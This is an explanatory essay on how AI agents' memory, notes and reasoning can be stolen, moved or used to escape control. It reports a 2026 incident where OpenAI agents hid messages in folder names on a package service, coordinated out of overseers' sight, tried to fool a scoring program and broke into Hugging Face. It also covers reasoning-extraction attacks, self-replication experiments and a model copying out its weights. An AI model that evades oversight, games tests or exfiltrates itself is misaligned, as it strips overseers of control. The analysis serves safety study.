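Other people had been using a similar method since July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* says that the operators manipulated the models into reproducing their reasoning, without breaking the encryption or getting into stored conversations. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI saw low-level activity from 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it counted 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, which would look harmless in any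 single account. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign.

OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models. It published no evidence for this and told Johnson that it was withholding further information for security reasons. Anthropic has made a similar accusation with somewhat more support. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts and later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Anthropic identified the company by matching details of the requests to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

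The companies fixed the flaw in August. OpenAI's fix stopped customers from sending one model's reasoning to a different model, but it did not cover compactions, because compaction ran on the same model that had produced the reasoning. *Stealing OpenAI Reasoning Traces via Compaction Smuggling* (Becker, 2026) describes how researchers at the security company Xint got GPT-5.6 Sol to include its reasoning in a compaction, then gave the compaction to two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which repeated the contents.

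OpenAI confirmed the problem, deployed a fix on 23 October and paid Xint $6,000. Mascellino (2026) notes in *OpenAI Compaction Flaw Exposed AI Reasoning to Researchers* that OpenAI had not described the fix publicly and that Xint's account included no statement from OpenAI.

It is unclear how much a thief could have gained from this flaw. Becker argues that it allowed large-scale distillation, and the attack worked at every level of reasoning effort that Xint tried. But the published example is 405 tokens of reasoning about a small puzzle, and Xint did not report training a model on anything it extracted. The July campaign is better evidence that somebody considered the reasoning worth a lot of effort.

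OpenAI's defences have since improved by its own measure. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. At the lower rate, an attacker would need about 500 attempts for each success. Someone with 15,000 accounts could manage that, but the failed attempts would give the company many chances to notice the attack.

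Lyu and colleagues' attacker needed only the actions that the service displayed, not the hidden reasoning. So hiding the reasoning protects most against a thief who wants to train a model with broad abilities, which also takes a huge amount of data. MiniMax, another Chinese company that Anthropic accused, had over 13 million exchanges with Claude, while a thief who only wants to automate court forms can manage with one exchange.

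### Who is wronged?

When someone steals weights, the main victim is the company that trained them. Stealing one folder from the purchasing agent could harm several parties. The folder might contain the firm's rules for choosing between bids, a confidential discount from a supplier, a remark that the head of purchasing is on sick leave, and a skill written by the software company that sells the agent. The supplier and the head of purchasing may never have used the agent, and they are the least likely to hear about the theft.

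In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the user is the one harmed. If a tool extracts a patient's medical history, the company that runs the agent may lose the patient's trust, but it still has its model and methods. Theft of the reasoning blocks can harm both developer and customer, because the same text can contain the developer's know-how and a customer's password.

It is harder to say whether Lyu and colleagues' attacker steals anything from the developer. The attacker pays for the service and learns from what the service displays. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, argues in a commentary on distillation that "theft" is the wrong word even for training a model on a closed model's output, because distillers don't break into the developer's systems to download weights or source code. LawAI also rules out a copyright claim, since distillation can't copy the parts of a model that copyright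 might protect, such as its software code.

LawAI's argument fits the rewritten skills better than the extracted ones. Working out from one run that you should check for four quarters is close to learning a trade by watching. But a near-copy of a skill file reproduces the developer's own text, perhaps including scripts, which looks much more like copying software.

Developers can lose money either way. Lyu and colleagues cite Harvey, which sells specialised legal agents and was valued at $11 billion in March 2026. If a customer can copy much of a specialised agent's skill for a few dollars, the developer has a reason to object even if no property right applies. The developer can still rely on the contract. OpenAI, for example, complained that the July campaign violated its terms of service.

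Customers have a claim to some of the same material. O'Shei objects to treating an agent's reasoning like proprietary weights, because users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to trace what the agent did. The reasoning isn't always reliable, but it often contains the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If customers can't read it, a faulty agent may run longer before anybody stops it.

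### Taking your own memory to a rival

A customer who downloads an agent's notes and gives them to a competing service may move exactly the same files as a thief, but the customer has a right to move at least some of them. Anthropic's Claude app offers a download of this kind. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026), one user's account, describes using it to investigate why Claude had forgotten parts of a very long story. The export included notes that the system had given the model after compactions, and the user had not seen these notes in the conversation.

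Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to receive personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another. EU regulators' guidance extends this to data that a service collects by observing the user, but not to conclusions it draws from that data. An agent's memory mixes all of these, and the agent may well write down only a conclusion ("probably vegetarian") without the observation behind it ("asked for vegetarian restaurants"). Exercising the right also must not harm other people's rights, which matters when a user's notes are full of information about colleagues.

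Someone who uses an agent at work may not be entitled to move its memory. If the purchasing firm changes providers, it has a good claim to take the agent's notes on its suppliers, though its contracts with them may limit who else can see the notes. If an employee takes the same notes to a new job at a competitor, the firm will probably call it theft, even if the employee wrote half of them. Neither the firm nor the employee is entitled to take the skill that came with the agent unless its developer allows it.

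The firm's notes and skills should work reasonably well with the new provider if its model is as good as the old one. Lyu and colleagues' results are encouraging, since their rewritten skills still worked after a change of both model and harness. The detailed instructions that help a thief run a stolen procedure on a cheap model would also help an honest customer avoid depending on one supplier.

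Encrypted state is much less portable. A new provider can't open the old provider's reasoning blocks or compactions, so an agent that switches providers mid-job loses them. In *What is reasoning*, software developer Armin Ronacher regrets that closed models hide their reasoning text, which is otherwise much like the rest of their output, but accepts that developers mostly have to live with it.

Defences against theft have made it even harder for customers to leave a provider. O'Shei reports that OpenAI now ties reasoning to the messages that came before it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the system discards the reasoning that followed, even though the customer is still using OpenAI's models. A firm that wants to be able to leave should therefore have its agent write important lessons in ordinary text files, but these are also the easiest part of the system to steal.

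## Can an AI system escape while its weights stay on the server?

The files that are easiest for a thief to copy are also the easiest for an agent to send away by itself. The purchasing agent's memory files and harness total about six megabytes, so it could send them in seconds. The agent could then resume work on a rented server abroad without any weights having left the company's data centre.

### Four ways to carry on

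Leike's definition of escape covers a model that copies out its own weights. The table compares this with three other ways an agent's work can continue after its owner's permission ends.

| What happens | What it needs to continue | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights leave | Powerful machines, money to pay for them, and a harness | Whoever runs the machines, or the police | Switch off every copy |
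| The harness and memory leave and call the original model | A cheap server, and a paid or stolen account with the provider | The provider, or the company that hosts the server | Close the account, or withdraw the model from everyone |
| The memory leaves and a public model reads it | A copy of the public model and a machine to run it | Whoever runs that machine | Switch off every copy, since nobody can withdraw the model |
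| Instructions stay behind for a later run | An owner who keeps using the system, and a later run that finds and follows them | The owner | Delete the instructions, or start later runs from a clean state |

A model that escapes with its weights doesn't depend on a provider, but a large model is hard to find hardware for. At two bytes per weight, the weights of Kimi K2.5 alone would fill the memory of 26 processors with 80 gigabytes each. A harness that calls a model hosted elsewhere can run on almost any computer.

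An agent can leave instructions for a later run without anything crossing the company's boundary. The owner ends one run, and the next run adopts its aims after reading a note in a shared folder or a memory file. The owner can stop this, but only if they know the note exists. Such text can also spread between AI applications. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated text that did so through the applications' retrieval stores, without any weights or harness moving with it.

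*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) uses the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face to distinguish actual break-ins from full escape. AI agents have broken out of the systems meant to contain them and into other people's systems, but full escape remains hypothetical.

### Is an account enough?

The argument that an agent can escape without its weights starts from the fact that an ordinary language model keeps nothing between calls. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) points out that, to persist, an agent therefore relies on memory that engineers add from outside the model. The purchasing agent differs from another customer's agent on the same model only in the text that the harness sends with each call, including its instructions, its notes on suppliers and the record of the job so far.

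A harness on a rented server can send the same text. The provider's computers will give the same range of answers, because they work from that text and the weights. So the agent can keep running if it has its files and a working account. It can buy an account if it has money, or use someone else's.

Many agents' harnesses already run outside the provider's buildings. The separation into three machines suits agents that run in the cloud, as a later note to *A basic systems architecture for AI agents* acknowledges, but it doesn't describe agents that people run on their own computers. A coding agent on a laptop often has its harness, notes and credentials in a few folders. If someone copies those folders to a second machine and runs the agent there, its requests to the provider look much the same as before, but the laptop's owner can no longer stop it by closing the lid.

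The copy could not reach conversations that the provider had stored under the old account, and it would lose access to the firm's order system once the firm changed its passwords. But the plain text notes would still work, and for most jobs they hold most of what the agent has learned.

### What the provider can still do

An agent whose weights stay on the server can't take a step unless the provider runs the calculation for it. The provider can refuse to run the next one, and it keeps all the powers over the model that Leike counted as control.

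Providers and governments do cut off access to models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two most recent frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order was unrelated to any escaped agent, but it would have stopped one that was using either model through a foreigner's account, even if nobody knew the agent was there.

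The provider can also read what the agent sends. Each call contains the agent's current notes and plans, mostly in ordinary language. A provider that has identified the account may therefore learn more by watching it for a day than by closing it immediately. Investigators could not read these messages if the model were running on its own stolen weights.

All this depends on someone noticing the agent. Last summer's distillation campaign ran for nearly four weeks before OpenAI stopped it, and one agent doing office work through one account would look far more ordinary than thousands of accounts trying to extract hidden reasoning. If the provider had a 10% chance of catching the agent each day, it would last ten days on average, and longer if it had other accounts. Withdrawing the model from everyone would certainly stop the agent, but a provider is unlikely to do that over one suspicious customer.

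Closing the agent's account with the model provider doesn't delete its files from the rented server, and whoever controls that server can restart the agent with a new account. But even after escaping its owner, an agent that relies on a closed model is seriously limited, because the provider can interrupt every copy at once.

### Models that nobody can withdraw

The supplier loses that power if the notes also work with a model that anyone can download. Moonshot, for instance, can't recall the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro from the people who have copies.

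The agent would still depend on a company for computing power. Most users of large public models rent them from hosting companies, which can close an account as easily as OpenAI can. But there are many hosting companies, in several countries, and if one refuses the agent, another may accept it. The agent could also run a smaller model on a rented machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the price of renting a processor that can run Qwen3.6-27B, a public model with 27 billion weights, at $1–2 an hour. That is $720–1,440 for a 30-day month, which a competent purchasing agent might well earn.

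The gap between Lyu and colleagues' strong and weak agents suggests that the agent loses ability in the move. An agent that left a leading closed model for a small public one might keep all its notes but be unable to do the work they describe.

That loss is partly temporary. Storing text costs almost nothing, so the notes could lie unused until a good enough public model came out. By Raschka's measure, the latest wait was 64 days. An agent that already ran on a public model would lose nothing by moving, since the provider was never the only one with that model.

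The provider's ability to cut off access is therefore a good defense against an agent that needs the best closed model, but a weak one against an agent that can manage with a slightly older model. A closed model could also set up a public one to continue its work, and researchers have already observed this in a test.

### Experiments in copying

In November 2024, METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, set out the case for worrying about rogue replication. It treated agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat. METR relied on analysis rather than experiment, and it considered agents running on weights that were no longer under their developer's control. It paid little attention to what those agents might have learned or remembered.

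AISI's RepliBench tests whether AI models can obtain weights, obtain computing power, install a copy and keep it running. On 11 of its 20 kinds of task, the success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models by summer 2025, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The leading models did best at the early stages, such as getting money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and keep access to them. RepliBench tests these skills separately, in simplified settings, so a high score doesn't mean that a model could carry out the whole sequence. Its tasks include copying weights, but none of the four areas covers preserving an agent's memory.

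Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They gave an agent one prompt and no further help. The agent had to find a flaw in a website on another computer, use it to take over that computer, install a model and a harness there, and start them. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered questions. The percentages below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

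| Model doing the work | Weights it installed | Runs without a refusal | Working copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 48 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 | 81% |

Refusals strongly affect some of these figures. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of its 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all attempts. Success rates still improved markedly between generations. Claude Opus 4, released nine months before Opus 4.6, had a 6% success rate, and GPT-5 never succeeded.

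The researchers also let copies make further copies. Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to three more, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy received the weights, the harness and the original prompt but no learned memory, so it began with no record of what its predecessor had found out. A memory file would have been easy to add, because the purchasing agent's notes are about one sixty-thousandth the size of Qwen3.5-122B, which is 119 gigabytes.

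Claude and GPT were running on their developers' servers and had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen instead of copying themselves. The 81% is how often Claude could hand a job to another model on a captured machine. It does not measure whether Claude could get its own weights out. In a minority of successful runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from a public website although a copy was available on the first machine and the prompt did not suggest downloading one. In those runs, the new system started running without any weights leaving the first machine.

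The targets were much easier than real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no defences, the agent knew the target's name in advance, and every target machine had the processors and disk space to run the model. In a longer series of tests with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell to 9% at the second machine and 6% at the third. At 6%, a copy has to attack about 17 suitable machines, on average, to make one new copy. Finding 17 poorly defended servers with expensive processors would probably be harder than breaking into them. But a successful copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days before a company detects an intruder.

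A replicator might not need expensive processors for much longer. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested models on cheap household electronics such as Android TV boxes. A model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models of up to 30 billion weights could do many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. In simplified tests, the larger GLM-5.2 could do the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

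They expected such a system to spread slowly, with the number of copies doubling over days. If the number doubled every three days, the system would spread from one device to about 1,000 in a month. It would have no central machine to switch off. Each copy could carry its weights along or download them again from a public site, so removing the file from that site would stop only the copies that relied on downloading it.

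These experiments measure whether a model can replicate when asked to, and there is less evidence that models would try unprompted. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests. But in 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took a staged opportunity to copy out its weights in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Despite the rising scores, both leading American developers have loosened their formal rules on replication. Anthropic dropped replication from the thresholds that trigger its stronger safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category that no longer delays a release.

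All these copies were meant to be identical to the original. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) compares two other arrangements in small artificial replicators. In one, each generation inherits a string of text and trains new weights from it. In the other, each generation inherits slightly altered weights and produces its own text. The alteration matters because perfect copies can't evolve. Agents with memories would vary even without altered weights, because each copy would write different notes. Copies whose notes helped them stay running would survive to make more, so a population might adapt even if every member had the same weights. This is a conjecture, but it is a reason to test replication with memory included.

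### Is it the same agent?

Suppose the firm's purchasing agent ran on Claude, and its notes are now on a rented server, where Kimi uses them to continue negotiating with suppliers. Either the agent has escaped or somebody has built a new agent from its notes. It depends on what has to stay the same for it to count as the same agent.

| Situation | Same weights? | Same memory? | Same goals? | Same causal history? |
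|---|---|---|---|---|
| The weights leave without the notes | Yes | No | Those that came from training | Yes, for the weights |
| The harness and memory call the original model | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| A public model reads the memory | No | Yes | Uncertain | Yes, for the notes |
| A later run finds instructions | Usually | Only the instructions | If the run accepts them | Yes, through the instructions |

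Weights are the easiest thing to compare, but they are a poor test of whether two agents are the same. Thousands of firms may run agents on one model, and nobody would call those agents the same. If identity required exactly the same weights, an agent built on Cursor's model would have become a different agent every five hours, when the model's weights changed.

The model may matter for a subtler reason. As a model reads a conversation, it computes and stores lists of numbers for each token and uses them to choose later words. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) argue that these numbers can work like beliefs and intentions. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "grab it", it had settled on "rabbit" before it wrote the line's first word. If a different model took over halfway through the line, it couldn't use the stored numbers. It would reread the text, compute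 its own, and perhaps end the line with "habit". Another server running the same model would rebuild almost exactly the same numbers. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that changing the model in mid-conversation probably means a new mind.

The view that Beckmann and Butlin defend most fully is that a mind is one model in one conversation. This view suits a conversation better than an agent with a job. The purchasing agent opens a new session every morning, and the stored numbers from the day before are usually gone, so on this view the firm has employed a new mind every day for six months. Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that a mind belongs to a persona, a stable character that a model adopts, which might last longer than one session.

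In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that when we talk to a language model, we are talking to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory. On that view, the same entity can continue when a different model takes over the thread. Extending the idea from a conversation to a folder of notes is a modest further step.

Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, consider two systems the same self to the degree that they hold similar memories, beliefs and goals as their own, and that these play similar roles in what the systems do. An agent moved to a new model can be the same self if both the memories, beliefs and goals and their roles survive the move. A new agent with only the old one's personality is not the same self, and neither is one that keeps its notes but no longer uses them. They propose testing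 this by moving an agent to a new model and checking its choices. If it used to choose chocolate and still describes itself as fond of chocolate, but now picks something else, the memory has survived but no longer guides its choices.

By that test, the agent on the rented server might be only partly the same agent. Lyu and colleagues' weak agent had the strong agent's skills but used them much less well. Having the right facts is not enough either. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may recall every fact about its identity when asked and still fail to act on its commitments, and that a retrieval system can make this worse by bringing up conflicting fragments. Yoshizawa and Kanai admit that nobody yet knows how to measure the similarity they mean.

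Goals are the hardest of the four to check. Some are written in the notes, such as "never pay more than last year's price". Others come from training, and even modest further training can change them. GPT-4o became hostile on unrelated subjects after researchers trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The refusal rates reported by Air and colleagues also suggest that goals depend heavily on the model. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of its runs against the first target, while Qwen3.6-35B refused in none, although the mix of prompts may have differed.

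Yoshizawa and Kanai give causal history no independent weight, so they would count an equivalent model with equivalent notes as the same self even if a stranger happened to write the notes. The philosopher Jonathan Birch argues that the steps of a conversation have too little in common for any lasting partner to exist, and calls the appearance of one a "persisting interlocutor illusion". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* objects that Birch assumes identity requires the same physical processes to continue. By that standard, a person who entered a teleporter and came out as an exact replica would have died.

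Beckmann and Butlin accept that there may be no single correct answer. The disagreement hardly matters for an agent that calls its original model from a rented server, because weights, memory and history all lead to the same answer. The question is harder when the notes survive but the model changes, which is also the case a provider can't stop.

### When the answer matters

Moore and Gottlieb's *Never forget where you came from* describes cases from the philosopher Derek Parfit's work in which it is an empty question whether a future person will be you. Parfit concluded that identity is not what we should care about. Similarly, most of the damage an escaped agent could do doesn't depend on whether it is the same agent. If the agent on the rented server tricks a supplier into paying a false invoice, the supplier loses the same money whether it is the firm's old agent or a new one with its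 notes. The police need to find the server and the account in either case.

The owner of a captured computer gains little from knowing that Claude broke in and Qwen ran there afterwards. The owner still has to remove the intruder, find out where else it went and close the flaw.

Whether an escaped agent still runs on its original model matters for predicting what it will do next. A firm that has spent months testing an agent knows how a particular model behaves with particular notes and tools. If the agent still runs on that model, many of the test results still apply, although the harness on the new server may lack the old safety checks. If a public model has replaced it, the notes may show what the agent knows and what it was trying to do, but the old tests are a poor guide to how far it will go to do it.

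How an AI might try to escape also depends on what it takes itself to be. *The Artificial Self*, a 2026 paper on self-models in AI, lists several possibilities, including the weights, a persona, one conversation, and the whole system with its tools and memory. A model that identified with its weights might resist having them changed, while one that identified with its persona might care little about the weights and try to get its writings into the next model's training data. In the paper's experiments, telling a model to adopt a different identity from this list could change its behaviour as much as giving it a different goal. So a company that protects only the weights is assuming that an AI that wanted to survive would want to save its weights.

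After an escape, the company also has to decide what to search for. A search for large files and heavily used processors may find stolen weights, but it will miss six megabytes of notes and code on a cheap server, whose requests to the company's own service can look like any other customer's.

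## What did OpenAI's agents pass from one run to the next in 2026?

The purchasing agent keeps its notes in a folder that its owner set up for them. In the spring of 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart used a software installation service as a shared memory. There they asked for help, passed on unfinished work and stored tools that later agents picked up. OpenAI erased the notes in early July without realising how much they mattered, and within three days the agents had a new place to leave notes.

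These agents broke into Hugging Face that month. The break-in is the best evidence so far of how state can outlast the run that produced it, though most accounts treat it as a hacking story. Some of that state was text, and some may have been in the model's weights.

### Notes in a package store

OpenAI's agents often need software packages during training and testing, but many have no internet access. So OpenAI ran an internal service called Artifactory, which fetched packages from outside and kept copies. Many agents used the same instance with the same credentials.

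According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the notes began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and saved a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents found notes like this and added their own. The shared credentials already let them write files, so they didn't have to break in. By 26 June they were exchanging exact instructions for reaching the internet through Artifactory.

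One of OpenAI's teams saw an agent using the notes in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the improvised message board, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that the on-call staff let the test continue. The agents' traffic then overloaded Artifactory, which went down late on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline on 5 July after finding that somebody had gained administrator access, and replaced it with a rebuilt version the next day. According to OpenAI, the rebuild erased the notes as a side effect. The people leading the response did not yet understand what the notes were for.

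### A second message board

Security tests resumed on 7 July with ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Some of the tasks are probably impossible, and 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

An agent stuck on one of these tasks found it could create folders in Artifactory. About seven hours later, it worked out that a folder's name could carry a message to other agents. Its first message was zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA. The folder listing ran in reverse alphabetical order, so the "zz" put messages at the top. Agents shared files by splitting each one across hundreds or thousands of folder names.

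Researchers from METR and Redwood Research later examined the board at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of those agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, using leaked credentials and previously unknown software flaws to take over servers and copy private data.

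The board spread a mistake as well as discoveries. Within hours, agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task without solving it. But after reading the published description of ExploitGym, they wrongly concluded that the scoring program would check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have just submitted their answers. Instead, hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool the scoring program, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the program worked.

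### How one agent briefed another

About ten hours after the board began, a new agent introduced itself and asked for the founder's full notes. It had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget left. The founder decided the newcomer could take over the research, compressed its own findings into a file, and posted it in pieces. The founder also passed on the mistaken belief about the scoring program.

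The newcomer saw from the file that the founder had already inspected one piece of source code, so it didn't repeat the work. It then began giving jobs to other agents, and while it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to it.

The founder was still running at the time and later tested another agent's technique. So this was a handover between two overlapping runs, and it doesn't show that an agent was trying to survive its own shutdown. Other state did outlast the agent that produced it.

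Some agents lost part of their memory when their containers reset to an earlier state. The messages they had posted stayed on the board, so agents began backing up notes there. After one reset, an agent found messages it had written but did not remember sending.

Other agents left working scripts behind. An agent normally stopped running once it had submitted its answer, so it never saw the scoring program run. Several agents therefore set up small scripts to watch for the program and report to the board. On 11 July, one of these scripts posted the beginning of the command that started the scoring program, after its agent had submitted its task. Later agents used this partial command to target their own scripts more precisely.

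Many of the agents that built the board stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. After 13 July, a later group of agents found the board and adopted the message-signing method the first group had devised to prevent impersonation.

The clearest case of one run using files left by another came on 19 July. Earlier agents had left key material and code for forging credentials in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read. Agents running the second model found these files, decrypted the key and made themselves administrators. The secret was in the files, so it didn't have to be stored in any model's weights. In the terms used for the purchasing agent, the files were tool state, and they were usable by a model trained differently from the one that left them.

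### Text or weights?

The rebuild in early July removed the old notes but did not change the main model. OpenAI says this model had been "trained during the window" in which the first board existed. If the notes from May and June influenced what agents did on 8 July, they most likely did so through the model's weights.

If an agent in training finds a note containing an answer it needs and completes its task, reinforcement learning makes the steps it took more likely, including searching shared storage for notes. After enough runs like this, a fresh copy of the model may look for other agents' notes, or leave its own, in a service that has never held any.

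OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that unauthorised communication stayed about equally common throughout, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. OpenAI concluded that training had reinforced the behaviour and had probably made agents more likely to think of a message board in July. It thinks the behaviour started as a by-product of teaching agents to work together using an official tool. If so, the model might have learned to look for partners even without any notes left in Artifactory.

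Independent rediscovery could also explain much of what happened. The founder of the July board tested what it could do with folders, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and only then wrote, "Could communicate via cache names!" Other agents were astonished to find the board. The founder didn't know that agents had set up a smaller board about five hours earlier by a different method. Two agents later introduced personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other, apparently independently. Copies of one model seem to find the same solutions quite often when they have similar tasks.

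The law firm Steptoe describes similar behavior in tests at the UK AI Security Institute, where separate agents, mostly running Anthropic's Mythos 5, left instructions and files for later agents in a public code repository. These agents had not trained with OpenAI's message board, but they may have had comparable training in teamwork, so the case doesn't show that a model would do this without any encouragement.

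The agents' surprise in July is only weak evidence that their weights did not carry the behaviour, because training can leave a model with a habit and no record of how it acquired it. Their use of a new method is also weak evidence, because OpenAI had blocked the old one. The most likely explanation is probably that training made agents more inclined to look for one another and the July agents worked out the details themselves. This is a judgement from incomplete evidence, and nobody has published an experiment that tests it.

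To test whether having the message board during training led agents to leave notes, researchers could start with two copies of the checkpoint from before the May training. They would train one on the original tasks with the board available, and the other on the same tasks with the agents properly isolated. They would then give both copies impossible tasks and a fresh, empty package service. If 300 of 1,000 agents from the first copy left notes, and only 30 of 1,000 from the second, the board's presence during training would explain most of the difference. If the two figures were close, rediscovery or the official teamwork training would better explain the notes. Comparing only the old and new checkpoints would not be enough, because the new one is also more capable.

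Researchers could also look for particular facts. OpenAI preserved the storage of the service it shut down in July, so researchers should be able to compare the old notes with the new agents' reasoning. If a new agent used a password or an unusual file name that had appeared only on the old board, before it could have read it anywhere else, the most likely source would be the agent's weights.

Outside researchers can't currently run these tests. OpenAI deactivated the model after the incident, and Wijk and colleagues could not question it. OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't use it either.

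OpenAI's second clean-up covered both the agents' stored messages and the model's weights, either of which could have carried behaviour from one run to the next. In early July, OpenAI had replaced the service and let the model continue. On 20 July, it disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, it had also locked down the model's weights, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and of others derived from it. Deleting messages does not remove a habit from the weights, and a derived model may inherit that habit.

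### The notes for "future versions"

In late July, before OpenAI had said anything publicly about a message board, Reuters reported that an agent had left notes "apparently for future versions of itself", with instructions for escaping OpenAI's internal constraints. The report relied on three unnamed people familiar with the matter, one of whom also said that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. NDTV's *AI Left Notes For Its Future Self To Escape Human Constraints* repeats the Reuters account and cites the same three people, so it isn't independent confirmation.

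*An OpenAI model left notes about how to evade containment*, a post responding to Reuters, points out that the phrase "future versions" could mean several things. An agent on a long task often writes notes for itself to read later, which is normal even if the contents are alarming. Notes meant for unrelated agents with separate tasks would be more worrying. The post asks whether the agent wrote in an ordinary memory file or somewhere outside its sandbox, and whether any other agent read the notes. A record of the agent's reasoning at the time would probably show who the notes were for.

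OpenAI has since confirmed part of this. Two of its staff described the notes at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*). OpenAI's August technical report confirms that agents shared ways around their restrictions, and says the notes often began as external memory for the agent that wrote them or as a test of some system. But OpenAI has not identified the notes that Reuters described or confirmed that an agent addressed any notes to a later model. The report also doesn't confirm the claim about disconnected monitoring, although agents did read credentials belonging to a monitoring tool. Reuters' sources may well have been loosely describing the Artifactory notes.

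### What left OpenAI?

OpenAI's shorter account and the two full reports don't describe any copying of weights, but they don't expressly rule it out either. It is reasonable to ask whether agents copied weights, because on 19 July agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read 956 stored secrets. According to OpenAI, that cluster supported the virtual machines in which agents ran their code. Given how the inference and execution servers are arranged, control of those machines doesn't automatically give access to the weights.

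OpenAI later moved the main model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. Any company might do this after such a break-in, so it isn't a sign that somebody took the weights. By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported finding a copy outside OpenAI.

Agents stored files in a stranger's account on an outside service, sent one of OpenAI's signing keys to an external site, and installed a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. The script could carry out an agent's commands but had no model of its own to make plans. Neither report suggests that an agent kept working after OpenAI stopped its run.

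Of the four situations in the previous section, the events inside OpenAI come closest to instructions left for a later run. The agents affected other companies' computers, but as far as anyone has shown, the model behind them stayed on OpenAI's. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time during the attack, but didn't know they were attacking anyone.

### What the investigators could examine

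OpenAI limited the outside investigation by Wijk and colleagues to events between 26 June and 13 July. Nearly all the evidence they reviewed dates from 7 July or later, and they saw only one transcript from before the rebuild. The investigation did not cover training, the May notes or the later break-in at OpenAI. Everything known about the possible role of the weights therefore comes from OpenAI. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims.

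Within those limits, the researchers had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which they estimate cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. Agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that the researchers sometimes missed for a while, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the transcripts contained faked tool results, although the fakes they found were small and obvious tests.

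OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report. The investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment, but they used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI.

OpenAI's report covers a longer period, but the company is investigating itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the report leaves out the exact prompt the agents received. Its wording would help show how much the agents had to work out for themselves. OpenAI's account had also changed since July, when its first statement (OpenAI, 2026) described models searching for test solutions and didn't mention notes.

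### The German wiki

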